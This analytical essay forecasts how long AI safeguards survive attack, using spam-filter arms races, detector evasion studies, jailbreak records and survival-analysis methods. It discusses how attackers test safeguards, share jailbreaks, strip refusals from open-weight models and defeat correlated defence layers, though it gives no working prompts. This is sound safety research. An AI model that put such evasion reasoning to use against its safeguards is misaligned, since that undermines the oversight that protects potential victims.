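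### A game between a filter and a spammer

The spammer in the model by Dalvi and colleagues looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get a message past the filter, and makes them only if:

cost of the changes < gain from getting the message through

One experiment tested spam filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A second filter, which calculated the spammer's best move in advance and allowed for it, missed only 93 under the same attack. Synonyms were harder to anticipate. When the spammer swapped words for others with similar meanings, the second filter missed 164 messages and the ordinary one missed 408.

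These results are extreme because the spammer knew exactly how the ordinary filter worked, and the second filter used exact figures for the spammer's costs. Real contests also go on for many rounds. When Dalvi and colleagues let theirs continue, it never reached a stable state. The spammer padded messages with words typical of legitimate mail until the filter began to treat those words as signs of spam, then switched to others. The filter gradually stopped treating the abandoned words as suspicious, so the spammer went back to them. Attackers in such a contest adapt constantly without getting further ahead. Goodman and colleagues suspected real spammers of rotating through old tricks in much the same way.

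The game between a spammer and a filter's owner can also reach an equilibrium, where neither side gains from another move. If the spammer disguised the message further, the lost sales would outweigh those gained from extra deliveries, and a stricter filter would block too much legitimate mail. The filter could then catch the same share of spam, though not all of it, for years.

### When a change pays for itself

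A simpler rule is more useful for thinking about speed: attackers adapt when the income a detector costs them exceeds the cost of changing. The time they need to recover that cost is:

days = cost of the change ÷ (daily income × share of income lost)

Suppose a spammer earns $1,000 a day and would have to spend $3,000 rewriting the software that builds the messages. If a new filter cuts income by 20%, the rewrite saves $200 a day and pays for itself in 15 days. If the filter cuts income by only 2%, the rewrite takes 150 days to pay for itself, and the spammer may never bother. A spammer who earns $10,000 a day and loses 2% would recover the expense in 15 days, so large operators should adapt first.

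The payback time shows only how strong the motive to adapt is, not how quickly a spammer will adapt. One spammer might notice the loss at once and have new software running in three days, while another might not check the accounts for a month. The change also has to keep working long enough to recover its cost. If the filter's owner responds after ten days, the rewrite has brought in $2,000 and cost $3,000, so a spammer who expects that response won't write it.

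Spammers don't publish their finances, so the rule is hard to check against real incomes. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from cases where something made the loss bigger, the change cheaper or the benefit shorter-lived.

### What speeds attackers up or slows them down

How much income an attacker loses to a detector depends partly on how many of the attacker's targets use it. A filter that blocks 80% of a spammer's messages to its users cuts the spammer's income by 20% if a quarter of the recipients use it, and by 2% if one in forty do. Mason suspected that spammers ignored the SpamAssassin rule because far more of their potential customers were behind AOL's filters.

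*Arms Race*, an early blog post about spam, predicted that Bayesian filters would be largely useless three months after a major internet provider adopted them. This was much too pessimistic, since Graham-Cumming still ranked adaptive Bayesian filters among the best methods in late 2004. Its underlying idea, that spammers attack popular filters first, fits the Hotmail case better. But spammers could also open Hotmail accounts and test their messages, so Hotmail's size may not be the whole explanation.

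*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how much such testing could help a spammer who didn't know how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek trained filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and let a simulated spammer send test messages to see which ones the filters blocked. The median number of tests needed to find a disguise that took few changes to the message ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the type of filter and the words the spammer could use. At 1,000 tests a day, that is about nine days in the easiest setting and almost nine months in the hardest. Lowd and Meek hadn't designed their method to minimize the number of tests, so a skilled spammer would probably need fewer. But the medians exclude the 16% to 28% of runs in which the method never got started.

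A detector's owners can slow attackers down by giving them less feedback. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, Pope describes a detector from the web security company Cloudflare that can recognise a bot without visibly reacting, so the bot's operator doesn't learn what gave it away. Cloudflare also plans to switch narrow rules on and off at random intervals. The approach makes sense in theory, but Pope is promoting Cloudflare's product and gives no figures for how much it delays attackers.

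How hard it is for attackers to adapt depends on what the detector looks at. Ramachandran and Feamster's *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* argues that spammers can alter a message's text with almost no effort, but that it is much harder for them to change their internet provider, range of network addresses or botnet. The researchers collected more than 10 million spam messages at one trap domain over about 18 months from August 2004. Most of the spam came from a few concentrated ranges of addresses.

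Spammers could easily replace individual addresses, however. About three-quarters of the infected machines were active for only one period of less than two minutes, so a list of individual addresses soon goes out of date. Even so, about 80% of the spam came from senders on at least one of eight blacklists. Spammers will also make a harder change if they have to. Ramachandran and Feamster thought that blacklists had all but ended the use of open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages for anyone.

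A detector that examines many features can still be easy to evade. In *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014) trained a classifier on 124 features of each website, using data collected over 40 days. It missed 0.79% of the malicious sites. They then simulated an attacker who knew the classifier and could alter each site's feature values. By altering six or seven features on average, the attacker raised the miss rate to 88–89%.

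Xu and colleagues also tried training the detector in advance on examples they had altered themselves. The detector missed 4% to 23% of malicious sites when they used the attacker's method of altering sites, and 48% to 81% when they guessed the wrong method. The training did little harm when nobody was attacking, raising false positives from 0.14% to at most 0.93%. The simulation ran in rounds rather than calendar time, so it doesn't show how long attackers take to adapt. It also altered only the figures describing a website, which is easier than altering a website that still has to work.

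Shared tools reduce the cost for each attacker. If ten spammers split the $3,000 rewrite, each pays $300, and even those losing only $20 a day recover it in 15 days. *Arms Race* suggests, without claiming to know spammers well, that the biggest ones talked to each other regularly and that a trick one of them discovered would soon reach the rest. Mason's other explanation for the slow response to the SpamAssassin rule was that many spammers used pirated software and couldn't get the updates. Both could be true if paying customers adapted as soon as a new version came out and everyone else kept using the old one. That would fit Sullivan's observation that spam changed very slowly, with occasional bursts.

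Finally, a defender who repairs the detector quickly leaves attackers less time to profit from each change. Pope writes that attackers change their methods in days, while conventional detection models go months without an update. In the example, a $3,000 rewrite that saves $200 a day yields a $3,000 profit if the owner repairs the filter monthly, but a $1,600 loss if the repairs are weekly.

But this assumes that the spammer has to start over after every repair. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether what an attacker learns about today's classifier would help against tomorrow's, but they didn't answer the question. If the second rewrite costs only $300 because most of the first one still works, the spammer earns that back in a day and a half, and weekly repairs are too slow to make rewriting unprofitable.

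### Why AI safeguards might fail sooner

Attackers can test an AI safeguard cheaply by sending a request and reading the answer. FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking the weakest leading model it tested would cost $58. But the company can see which account sends each request, and an account that sends thousands of forbidden requests stands out, unlike a spammer's test account at Hotmail, which could look like any other. Cheap testing therefore helps attackers more against companies that don't monitor accounts closely.

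Attackers can also share jailbreaks publicly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user who recommended a tool for it. Copying a working technique saves the hours that went into finding it, so sharing should greatly shorten the time from first bypass to widespread use. But the company can also read public posts, then test and block what it finds there. I expect public jailbreaks to spread quickly but stop working sooner than the ones criminals trade privately.

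AI could do much of the attackers' work. Lawfare describes a report by OALABS Research on a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Attackers could also use models to look for jailbreaks, and AISI already has an automated method for generating them. If AI cuts the price of a $3,000 change to $300, far more attackers will find it worthwhile. Defenders can automate the same search, and few attackers could match the computing power OpenAI used on it for GPT-5.6. But AISI still found jailbreaks in that model, so using more computing power than attackers doesn't guarantee that defenders will find every jailbreak first.

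The most serious difference from spam is that one success may be enough. The switching rule assumes that attackers want a steady income, which someone planning a mass poisoning doesn't need. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government testers now treat a major terrorist attack carried out with AI's help as a credible concern. Suppose 100 people try to get such help and each has a 1% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

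1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

A spam filter that stopped 99% of spammers would be a triumph, but this safeguard would probably fail.

The usual reply is that serious help takes many exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs 100 exchanges and each has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguard, the chance that all of them do is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%

That calculation assumes that each exchange succeeds or fails independently. With a universal jailbreak, the exchanges tend to succeed or fail together, so the attacker's chances are much closer to 95% than to 0.6%. The reply is therefore convincing only if the model's jailbreaks are all narrow. Even with good answers, the attacker still needs the materials and practical skill to carry out the attack.

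### Why they might last longer

A company that runs its model on its own servers can repair a safeguard for every user at once, whereas a SpamAssassin update helped only the organisations that installed it. But the company can repair only the weaknesses it knows about, so central repair defends well against techniques that become public but much less well against those that criminals keep secret.

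Account bans raise the penalty for a failed attempt only if opening another account is hard. Anecdotal evidence suggests that Google's text-message check made Gmail accounts hard to buy, which is encouraging. But AI companies may know too little about their customers to enforce a strict ban, as Anthropic did when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals.

Layered checks help most when the layers make different mistakes. Suppose refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If the mistakes are unrelated, 0.1% of the requests get past all three. If the same disguise fools all three, 10% get through, as many as with a single layer. The real figure will usually be somewhere between, and attackers will look for disguises that work on every layer. Two classifiers that read the same text are more likely to share a weakness than a classifier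 and a check on the user's history.

An attacker may also need several kinds of forbidden help. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block requests about ransomware, evading antivirus software, covert channels and removing stolen data, among other things. An extortionist whose jailbreak unlocked only one of these would still have to do the rest, but may already know how or get help from a weaker model.

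Few people have both the motive to cause a catastrophe and the skill to defeat a strong safeguard, whereas spam was a business that attracted many capable people. But the skill and the motive can come from different people. Michigan Public interviewed the developer of a tool that removes models' refusals. The developer objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable and sees AI as a tool like a search engine. The same report mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The shortage of skilled attackers therefore offers real protection only if they keep their methods private or the company blocks those methods quickly.

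Attackers can also switch to another model, whereas spammers had to get past the filters on their targets' inboxes. Suppose a criminal could earn $1,000 a day with the best model and $900 with one that has no working safeguards. The best model's safeguard costs this criminal only $100 a day, so a $3,000 jailbreak takes 30 days to pay for itself. If the unprotected model improves until it brings in $990 a day, the jailbreak takes 300 days. The safeguard might then go unbroken for a long time simply because attackers have a good alternative.

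### Models that anyone can download

The alternative is often an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers can't recall such a model, and that users can get past its built-in safeguards by jailbreaking it or training it further. AISI adds that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, repair its safeguards and control access. They can put better safeguards on the next version, but they can't update the copies people already have, so for those copies there is no developer response time to measure.

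Removing a model's refusals used to take time and expertise. According to Michigan Public, a free tool can now do it in a few minutes. In May 2026, Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. This suggests that many open-weight models are now first bypassed very soon after release, though the count doesn't measure misuse and many of the entries may be versions of the same few models.

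The Chinese company Z.ai has released two of the most capable open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, released in June, rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on long tasks at about half the running cost. Z.ai published no safety framework for it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Baptista and Chen reported that for its successor, GLM-5.3, the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

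Anyone running GLM-5.3 on their own computer can presumably leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the safeguards trained into the model are sure to come with the download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues were writing for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but one would expect a large gap between a model with several working layers of safeguards and a model with one.

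So far, easy bypasses haven't led to a known disaster. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The case is censored after a short observation period, and attacks may be hard to trace to a model that runs on private computers. Still, the case counts against the idea that serious harm follows as soon as a safeguard fails.

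Attackers may need time to organise. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market to develop in access to open-weight models and in software for using them, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords. If that happens, less skilled criminals could buy what they can't set up themselves. Lawfare judged that open-weight models were speeding up expert hackers but couldn't yet run entire campaigns on request.

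Developers have some options before release, and the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* argues that they can meaningfully reduce the risks. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Michigan Public mentions early research in which filtering out content about biological weapons reduced harmful answers. An attacker who removes such a model's refusals gains less, because the model knows less. The attacker could try to teach it the missing material, but would need to have it first. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, since programmers need to understand software flaws to fix them.

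Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models matter. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given it only to selected organisations. Its restrictions therefore kept roughly that level of ability from the public for about five months at most, and stronger safeguards couldn't have extended that time. The selected organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, so the delay helped defenders, provided they also fixed what they found.

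## Turning past lags into a forecast

A forecaster estimating how long attackers will take to adapt to the next AI safeguard can start from about 20 dated lags. The lags in the top rows of the table below end at someone's demonstration, those in the middle rows at a move by real attackers, and those in the bottom rows at a widespread change or a specified drop in detection.

| Detector | Start | Stop | Lag | Censored? | Evidence |
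|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 cyber safeguards | Launch, July 2026 | Universal jailbreak | Before launch | No | Government testers |
| Claude Fable 5 | Release, June 2026 | Narrow bypass | At most 3 days | No | Company and press accounts |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Public challenge opens | Universal jailbreak | At most 7 days | No | Contest record |
| Claude Fable 5 | Release, June 2026 | Universal jailbreak | Over 21 days, about 3 with public access | Yes | Company statement |
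| Anthropic's classifier prototype | Bounty opens | Universal jailbreak | Over 2 months | Yes | Contest record |
| reCAPTCHA images | Launch, December 2014 | Published attack | 1–2 years | No | Research paper |
| EZ-Gimpy | 2000 at the earliest | Reported attack | Under 3 years | No | Press and research paper |
| Pleiades | Publication, 2012 | Published attack | 5 years | No | Research paper |
| Some Hotmail filters | Deployment | Spammers adapt | Within a week | No | Insiders' recollection |
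| Conficker name blocking | Announcement, February 2009 | New version spreads | 20 days | No | Analysis of the malware |
| Asirra on Club Bing | Deployment, December 2009 | Solutions on sale | 40 days | No | Researchers' observation |
| Turnitin's AI detector | Launch, April 2023 | Evasion service opens | 1–2 months | No | Launch dates |
| Conficker name blocking | Announcement, February 2009 | Update without domain names | 54 days | No | Analysis of the malware |
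| SpamAssassin 2.50's point-subtracting rules | Release, February 2003 | Spam exploits them | At most 75 days | No | Change log |
| SpamAssassin's Bayesian filter | Release, February 2003 | Invisible text in spam | At most 7 months | No | Release notes, cause uncertain |
| Letter-based domain detectors | Publication, 2010 | Malware uses real words | About 3 years | No | Analysis of malware, cause doubtful |
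| Microsoft's macro block | Announcement, February 2022 | Macro attachments down 66% | Under 5 months | No | Security company's counts |
| One SpamAssassin rule | Release, September 2004 | Most senders drop the pattern | Over 8 months | Yes | Project's spam collection |
| Drebin | January 2015 | Score below 0.7 | 10–12 months | No | Laboratory test, no attackers |
| Drebin | January 2015 | Score below 0.5 | 22–24 months | No | Laboratory test, no attackers |

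Demonstrations came from before launch to five years after it. Excluding the letter-based domain detectors, the first moves by real attackers fall in a narrower range, from under a week to seven months. The lags in the bottom rows range from a few months to about two years.

The choice of stop also matters for a single detector, as the two rows for Drebin show. The bounty for Anthropic's prototype counted only a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but Willison thought one covering only some of them would also have revealed a worrying gap. If the bounty had counted partial jailbreaks, the prototype might not be a censored case.

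Experts broke some AI safeguards within days, whereas researchers took years to break the older detectors. Much of that difference probably comes from AI companies now inviting experts to attack their safeguards before or just after release.

The median lag for real attackers, across the seven detectors in the middle rows, is about six to eight weeks, counting Conficker once and treating upper limits as the actual lags. This is the table's closest figure to a base rate for use in the wild, but it is weak because there are only seven cases, and most were recorded because the attackers did something noticeable. It also combines changes that worked with changes that may not have.

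Mireles and colleagues treat their time measures as random variables, so even one long contest produces a spread of lags. A forecast should therefore give the probability that a safeguard lasts one month, six months or a year, which can't be worked out from a median alone.

### Survival, hazard and unfinished cases

The survival function, S(t), is the chance that a detector is still undefeated after time t. It starts at 100% and can only fall. The hazard is the chance per month that a detector still standing is defeated. If the hazard stays constant at λ, then:

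S(t) = e^(−λt), with a half-life of 0.693 ÷ λ

Suppose somebody watches ten safeguards, and "defeat" always means the first use in the wild. Attackers defeat four of them, after one, two, three and four months. The other six are still standing after five months, when the observation ends. There are three ways to calculate an average life:

- Dropping the six survivors gives (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5 months.
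- Pretending that all six fell on the last day gives (10 + 30) ÷ 10 = 4 months.
- Dividing all the time observed by the number of defeats gives 40 ÷ 4 = 10 months.

The last figure, ten months, is the right one if the hazard is constant. The survivors contributed 30 months in which attackers could have succeeded but didn't, and the other two methods discard most of that information. The corresponding hazard is 0.1 a month, which predicts that 61% of safeguards will survive for five months, close to the 60% that did in the example.

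In practice, observation ends at different times for different cases. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is to count at each defeat only the detectors that were standing and under observation just before it. If the owner of one of the six survivors had withdrawn it after two and a half months, seven safeguards would have been at risk when the third defeat came. The estimated chance of surviving past four months would be:

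9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 57%

The same method could handle Fable 5's suspension, by leaving the model out of the count while it was offline.

### A worked forecast

Four defeats in 40 detector-months (a detector-month is one detector watched for one month) suggest a hazard of 0.1, but four is a small number. The true hazard could easily be 0.05 or 0.2. A common way to express this uncertainty is a gamma distribution, which here gives each possible hazard λ a weight proportional to:

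λ³ × e^(−40λ)

The average of this distribution is 0.1 and its standard deviation is 0.05. Averaging the survival function e^(−λt) over all the possible hazards gives a simple formula:

S(t) = (40 ÷ (40 + t))⁴

| Months | Chance of lasting if the hazard is known to be 0.1 | Chance of lasting if the hazard is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55% | 57% |
| 12 | 30% | 35% |
| 24 | 9% | 15% |

Uncertainty makes long survival more likely, because the hazard might turn out to be low. It also means that a safeguard's own record is informative. One that has lasted six months has a better chance of lasting six more than it had at launch:

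S(12) ÷ S(6) = (46 ÷ 52)⁴ = 61%

Lasting those six months is some evidence that the safeguard's hazard was low to begin with, provided people were attacking it during that time. The safeguard itself hasn't become stronger. If everyone knew that the hazard was exactly 0.1, the chance of it lasting six more months would stay at 55% however long it had already lasted.

With only four defeats, a single case can change the forecast noticeably. If one had not counted as a defeat, because the attackers got nothing useful, the chance of lasting six months would be 66%. If there had been a fifth defeat in the same 40 months, the chance would be 50%.

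The model assumes that the cases are comparable and that each detector has a constant but unknown hazard. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI safeguards. The hazard probably jumps when somebody publishes a technique, and it may fall when attackers move on to a newer model. The formula also treats each defeat as independent evidence, but a single jailbreak that works on several models can produce several defeats.

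A mixture of fast and slow cases causes more trouble. Suppose half of all safeguards last a week on average and the other half last two years. The overall average is about a year, and a single constant hazard based on it would give a new safeguard a 61% chance of lasting six months. The true chance is 39%, because nearly all of the short-lived half will have failed by then. A safeguard that has already lasted a month is almost certainly from the long-lived half, so its chance of lasting six more months is 77%, but the single hazard still gives 61%.

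The gamma model can represent moderate differences between detectors, but the version above has only one peak, so it can't represent two separate groups. The evidence so far suggests such groups may exist. AISI's jailbreak times differed widely between companies, and even between types of request to the same model. With data like these, it is better to forecast each group separately and then judge which group the new safeguard belongs to.

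### Choosing the reference class

The argument for starting a forecast from past lags comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information even when they have little of it. For example, a builder schedules work as if there will be no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Each is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be high. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually take.

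The engineers who build a safeguard can list the attacks they know about and explain why each one fails, but an attacker needs only one that works, and it may not be on the list. A forecast based on past lags takes unlisted attacks into account, because attackers used them to beat some past detectors.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Estimate how outcomes in that class are distributed.
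3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, and move it further if predictions are poor.

The last step can be written as:

forecast = class average + c × (own estimate − class average)

Here c runs from 0, if the expert's impressions have no predictive value, to 1, if they predict perfectly. Suppose safeguards in the class last six months on average, and an expert who has examined a new one expects it to last 24 months. If c is 0.2, the forecast is 6 + 0.2 × (24 − 6) = 9.6 months. Nobody has published the data needed to estimate c for AI safeguards. Collecting it would require experts to record how long they expect new safeguards to last, then wait to see how long they do.

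Kahneman and Tversky warned that they hadn't tested the procedure systematically. Planners have since used versions of it on a large scale. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) presented its first use in practical project management, mainly on transport projects, and reported that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues) reviewed 61 articles and found a generally positive record with important exceptions. In one study, the method outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. In Iceland, it had no clear benefit for road projects, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already good.

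A pessimistic base rate can also do harm. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which the method would have stopped some worthwhile dams as well as some bad ones. A company that expected every safeguard to fail within weeks might likewise withhold models it could have released safely.

Some critics think cost overruns come more from complexity and honest error than from optimism. They also object that adjusting a forecast to match past results doesn't explain those results. The second objection matters more for safeguards, because two detectors that each lasted a year count the same in the base rate, even if one lasted because it was strong and the other because nobody bothered to attack it.

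The most familiar problem is choosing the reference class. The Wikipedia article *Reference class forecasting* calls arguments over this choice "reference class tennis". In its example, someone predicting how long a psychology textbook will take could look at all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. A study of 52 projects, reviewed by Cantarelli and colleagues, found that matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left to compare.

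People forecasting how long AI safeguards will last have plenty of room to choose past cases that fit their expectations. Someone who expects a quick defeat can pick large services where attackers could test freely, and cite Hotmail's week, while someone who expects a long life can pick filters that few attackers cared about, and cite the SpamAssassin rule. A very broad class of cases gives good reason to expect eventual defeat, but doesn't help predict when. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* page notes that researchers described attacks like jailbreaks more than ten years ago, yet the company knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

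There are several replies to the problem:

- **Use more than one class.** If three reasonable classes give 40%, 55% and 60%, the choice hardly matters. If they give 5% and 90%, the forecaster should admit that the record doesn't settle the question.
- **Weight cases by similarity.** Cantarelli and colleagues describe methods that keep the broad class but count the most similar cases more heavily. The weights are still partly a matter of judgement, and there have been few tests of them.
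- **Change the units.** Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing cost overruns in per cent, since costs themselves differ too much between projects. For detectors, the number of repairs survived or the hours of attack withstood might be easier to compare than days.
- **Combine the classes.** The broad class supplies a starting estimate, and the narrow class then updates it. One study in the review found that a combination of this kind had lower errors than either forecast alone.

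Combining classes is especially useful when the narrow class contains no defeats. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers, reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak that consistently extracted highly detailed answers to all the target questions. If a forecaster used only cases like that, the exponent in the formula would be zero and a safeguard's chance of lasting any length of time would be 100%, which is absurd.

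If the forecaster instead treats the broad class as worth one defeat in ten detector-months, a new safeguard would have a 10 ÷ 16 = 63% chance of lasting six months. If it survived for five months, the total would be one defeat in 15 months, and the chance of six more would be 15 ÷ 21 = 71%. But if the forecaster gave the broad class its full weight of four defeats in 40 months, surviving those five months would raise the chance of six more to only 61%. No formula can set the weight, because it depends on how closely the forecaster thinks spammers and puzzle-solvers resemble jailbreakers.

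### Cases missing from the record

Even a well-chosen class contains only the cases that somebody recorded. The omissions bias the lags in both directions:

- **Famous breaks are over-recorded.** Conficker is one example, and published attacks on CAPTCHAs are probably another. This makes detectors look weaker than they were.
- **Quiet survivors go uncounted.** Hundreds of SpamAssassin rules presumably worked for years without anyone writing about them. Leaving them out also makes lags look too short.
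- **Unnoticed bypasses make recorded lags too long.** Criminals hide what works, so a true lag may be months shorter than the recorded one, and a supposed survivor may already have fallen.

We can use the ten invented safeguards to illustrate how large these effects might be. Suppose the observer overlooked ten more safeguards that had each survived five months of use. Separately, suppose attackers had secretly defeated two of the six known survivors after two months.

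| Correction | Defeats and detector-months | Chance of lasting six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 in 40 | 57% |
| Add the quiet survivors | 4 in 90 | 77% |
| Add the secret defeats | 6 in 34 | 38% |
| Add both | 6 in 84 | 66% |

The biases partly cancel in this example only because of the numbers chosen. For AI safeguards, secret defeats may well be the bigger problem, since the public sees little of what happens on a company's servers. For spam rules, quiet survivors probably matter more, because anyone with an archive can see when spammers drop a technique.

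Recent cases are biased toward short lags. A safeguard released in June 2026 can't have a recorded lag of more than six months by early December. A list of defeated safeguards from 2026 will therefore contain only short lags, even if most of the safeguards released that year last for a decade. Counting the undefeated safeguards as censored cases corrects for this, but it requires a full list of releases as well as a list of breaks.

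### Earlier forecasts

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted the end of a similar contest, telling an audience at Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*, senders might have to solve a puzzle that only a person could do, or their computers might have to do a calculation that would be too expensive for a mass mailer. Gates thought the most promising method was to let people charge strangers for unwanted email. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* adds that the forecast depended on a way to verify senders' identities.

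Spam made up about 60% of email at the time, according to a filtering company cited in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*. Prince (2009) pointed out in *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* that spam was still a nuisance to company networks five years later. Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* that Microsoft itself later put spam at 97% of all email. The two percentages come from different companies, but spam clearly hadn't gone away.

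Whether the forecast failed completely depends on what counts as stopping spam. A Microsoft spokesman gave Datamation a milder version, that spam would fall to a "very manageable level" within a couple of years. That was wrong about the amount sent but closer to the truth about the amount people saw. Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft’s Spam Solution Promise* observed that filters had arguably made spam much less of a problem for the people who used them.

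Gates's forecast relied on singular information, describing how spam would end if certain plans worked. The favourite plan, payment, never came into general use. Someone using past cases would have asked how often a new defence had ended a whole type of abuse within two years. *A Survey of Learning-Based Techniques of Email Spam Filtering* (Blanzieri and Bryl, 2008) gave a rough answer for spam: a new method's performance usually declines after deployment because spammers work against whatever succeeds.

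Blanzieri and Bryl also described Goodman and colleagues, a little unfairly, as "quite optimistic" for expecting a combination of methods to bring probable final victory over spammers in the near future. Goodman and colleagues hoped to solve email spam and thought that learning systems might one day respond faster than spammers could adapt, but they expected spammers to move to other applications and gave no date. Without a date, their hope can't be checked against what happened, so Gates's bolder forecast is more useful for learning from past mistakes.

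In 2024 the researcher davidad, a programme director at a British government research agency, publicly made a similar prediction about AI, that jailbreaks would be a solved problem by the end of that year. John David Pressman posted a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, which let people bet on it. By mid-December the price implied a 4% chance.

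The discussion under the question shows why such forecasts are hard to judge. In September 2024 one commenter pointed out that three models were still unbroken in a jailbreaking competition with about 500 registrants. Another replied that such models refused even to explain how to grow roses. Pressman agreed that a solution counted only if a company would be willing to deploy it. The outcome also depended on whether three respected figures said publicly that the problem was solved.

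Nobody seems to have published a probability forecast of how long a particular AI safeguard will last, with a defined event marking its end, so there is no track record to check the method against. One usable forecast could be the probability that outsiders will confirm a universal cyber jailbreak of a named model within six months of its release. The forecaster would also have to specify how to score the forecast if the company withdraws the model or changes the rules.

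### How long a safeguard needs to last

Whether six months of protection is enough depends on what happens in the meantime. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, offers a way to judge this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A policy aimed at the most advanced models can concentrate on a few very expensive systems, but one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more and more systems as that ability becomes cheaper.

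Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first models with a dangerous ability and that ability's wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by strengthening computer networks or stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made the broader case for reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread.

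A safeguard on a closed model is most useful during the buffer, because once an open-weight model can do the same thing, attackers can use that instead. The safeguard's useful life is therefore the shorter of its own survival time and the length of the buffer. Lasting through the buffer is much easier than keeping attackers out forever, which has zero probability under any constant hazard above zero.

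Several groups estimated the gap between closed and open-weight models in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated it for hacking ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, covered hacking and overall ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* used the length of the tasks models can complete, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used a general index of scores.

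| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Several, to September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
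| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |

Most of the estimates lie between four and seven months, and the outlier shows that the length of the lag also depends on which events start and end the count. When the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro released its weights on 4 November, the model matched the score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, no better open-weight model was available, and Raschka put the gap at 93 days. The 64-day figure is the better measure of a buffer because it runs from the first public closed model at that level to the first open one. The gap on a given date measures how long ago a closed model first matched the best current open-weight model, so it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released.

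Even 64 days may understate the time defenders had, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. But only a company and its partners can prepare while its model is private. AISI's figures may overstate the time defenders had, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. AISI also warns against applying its results to anything but hacking, so a forecast for biology would need its own estimate.

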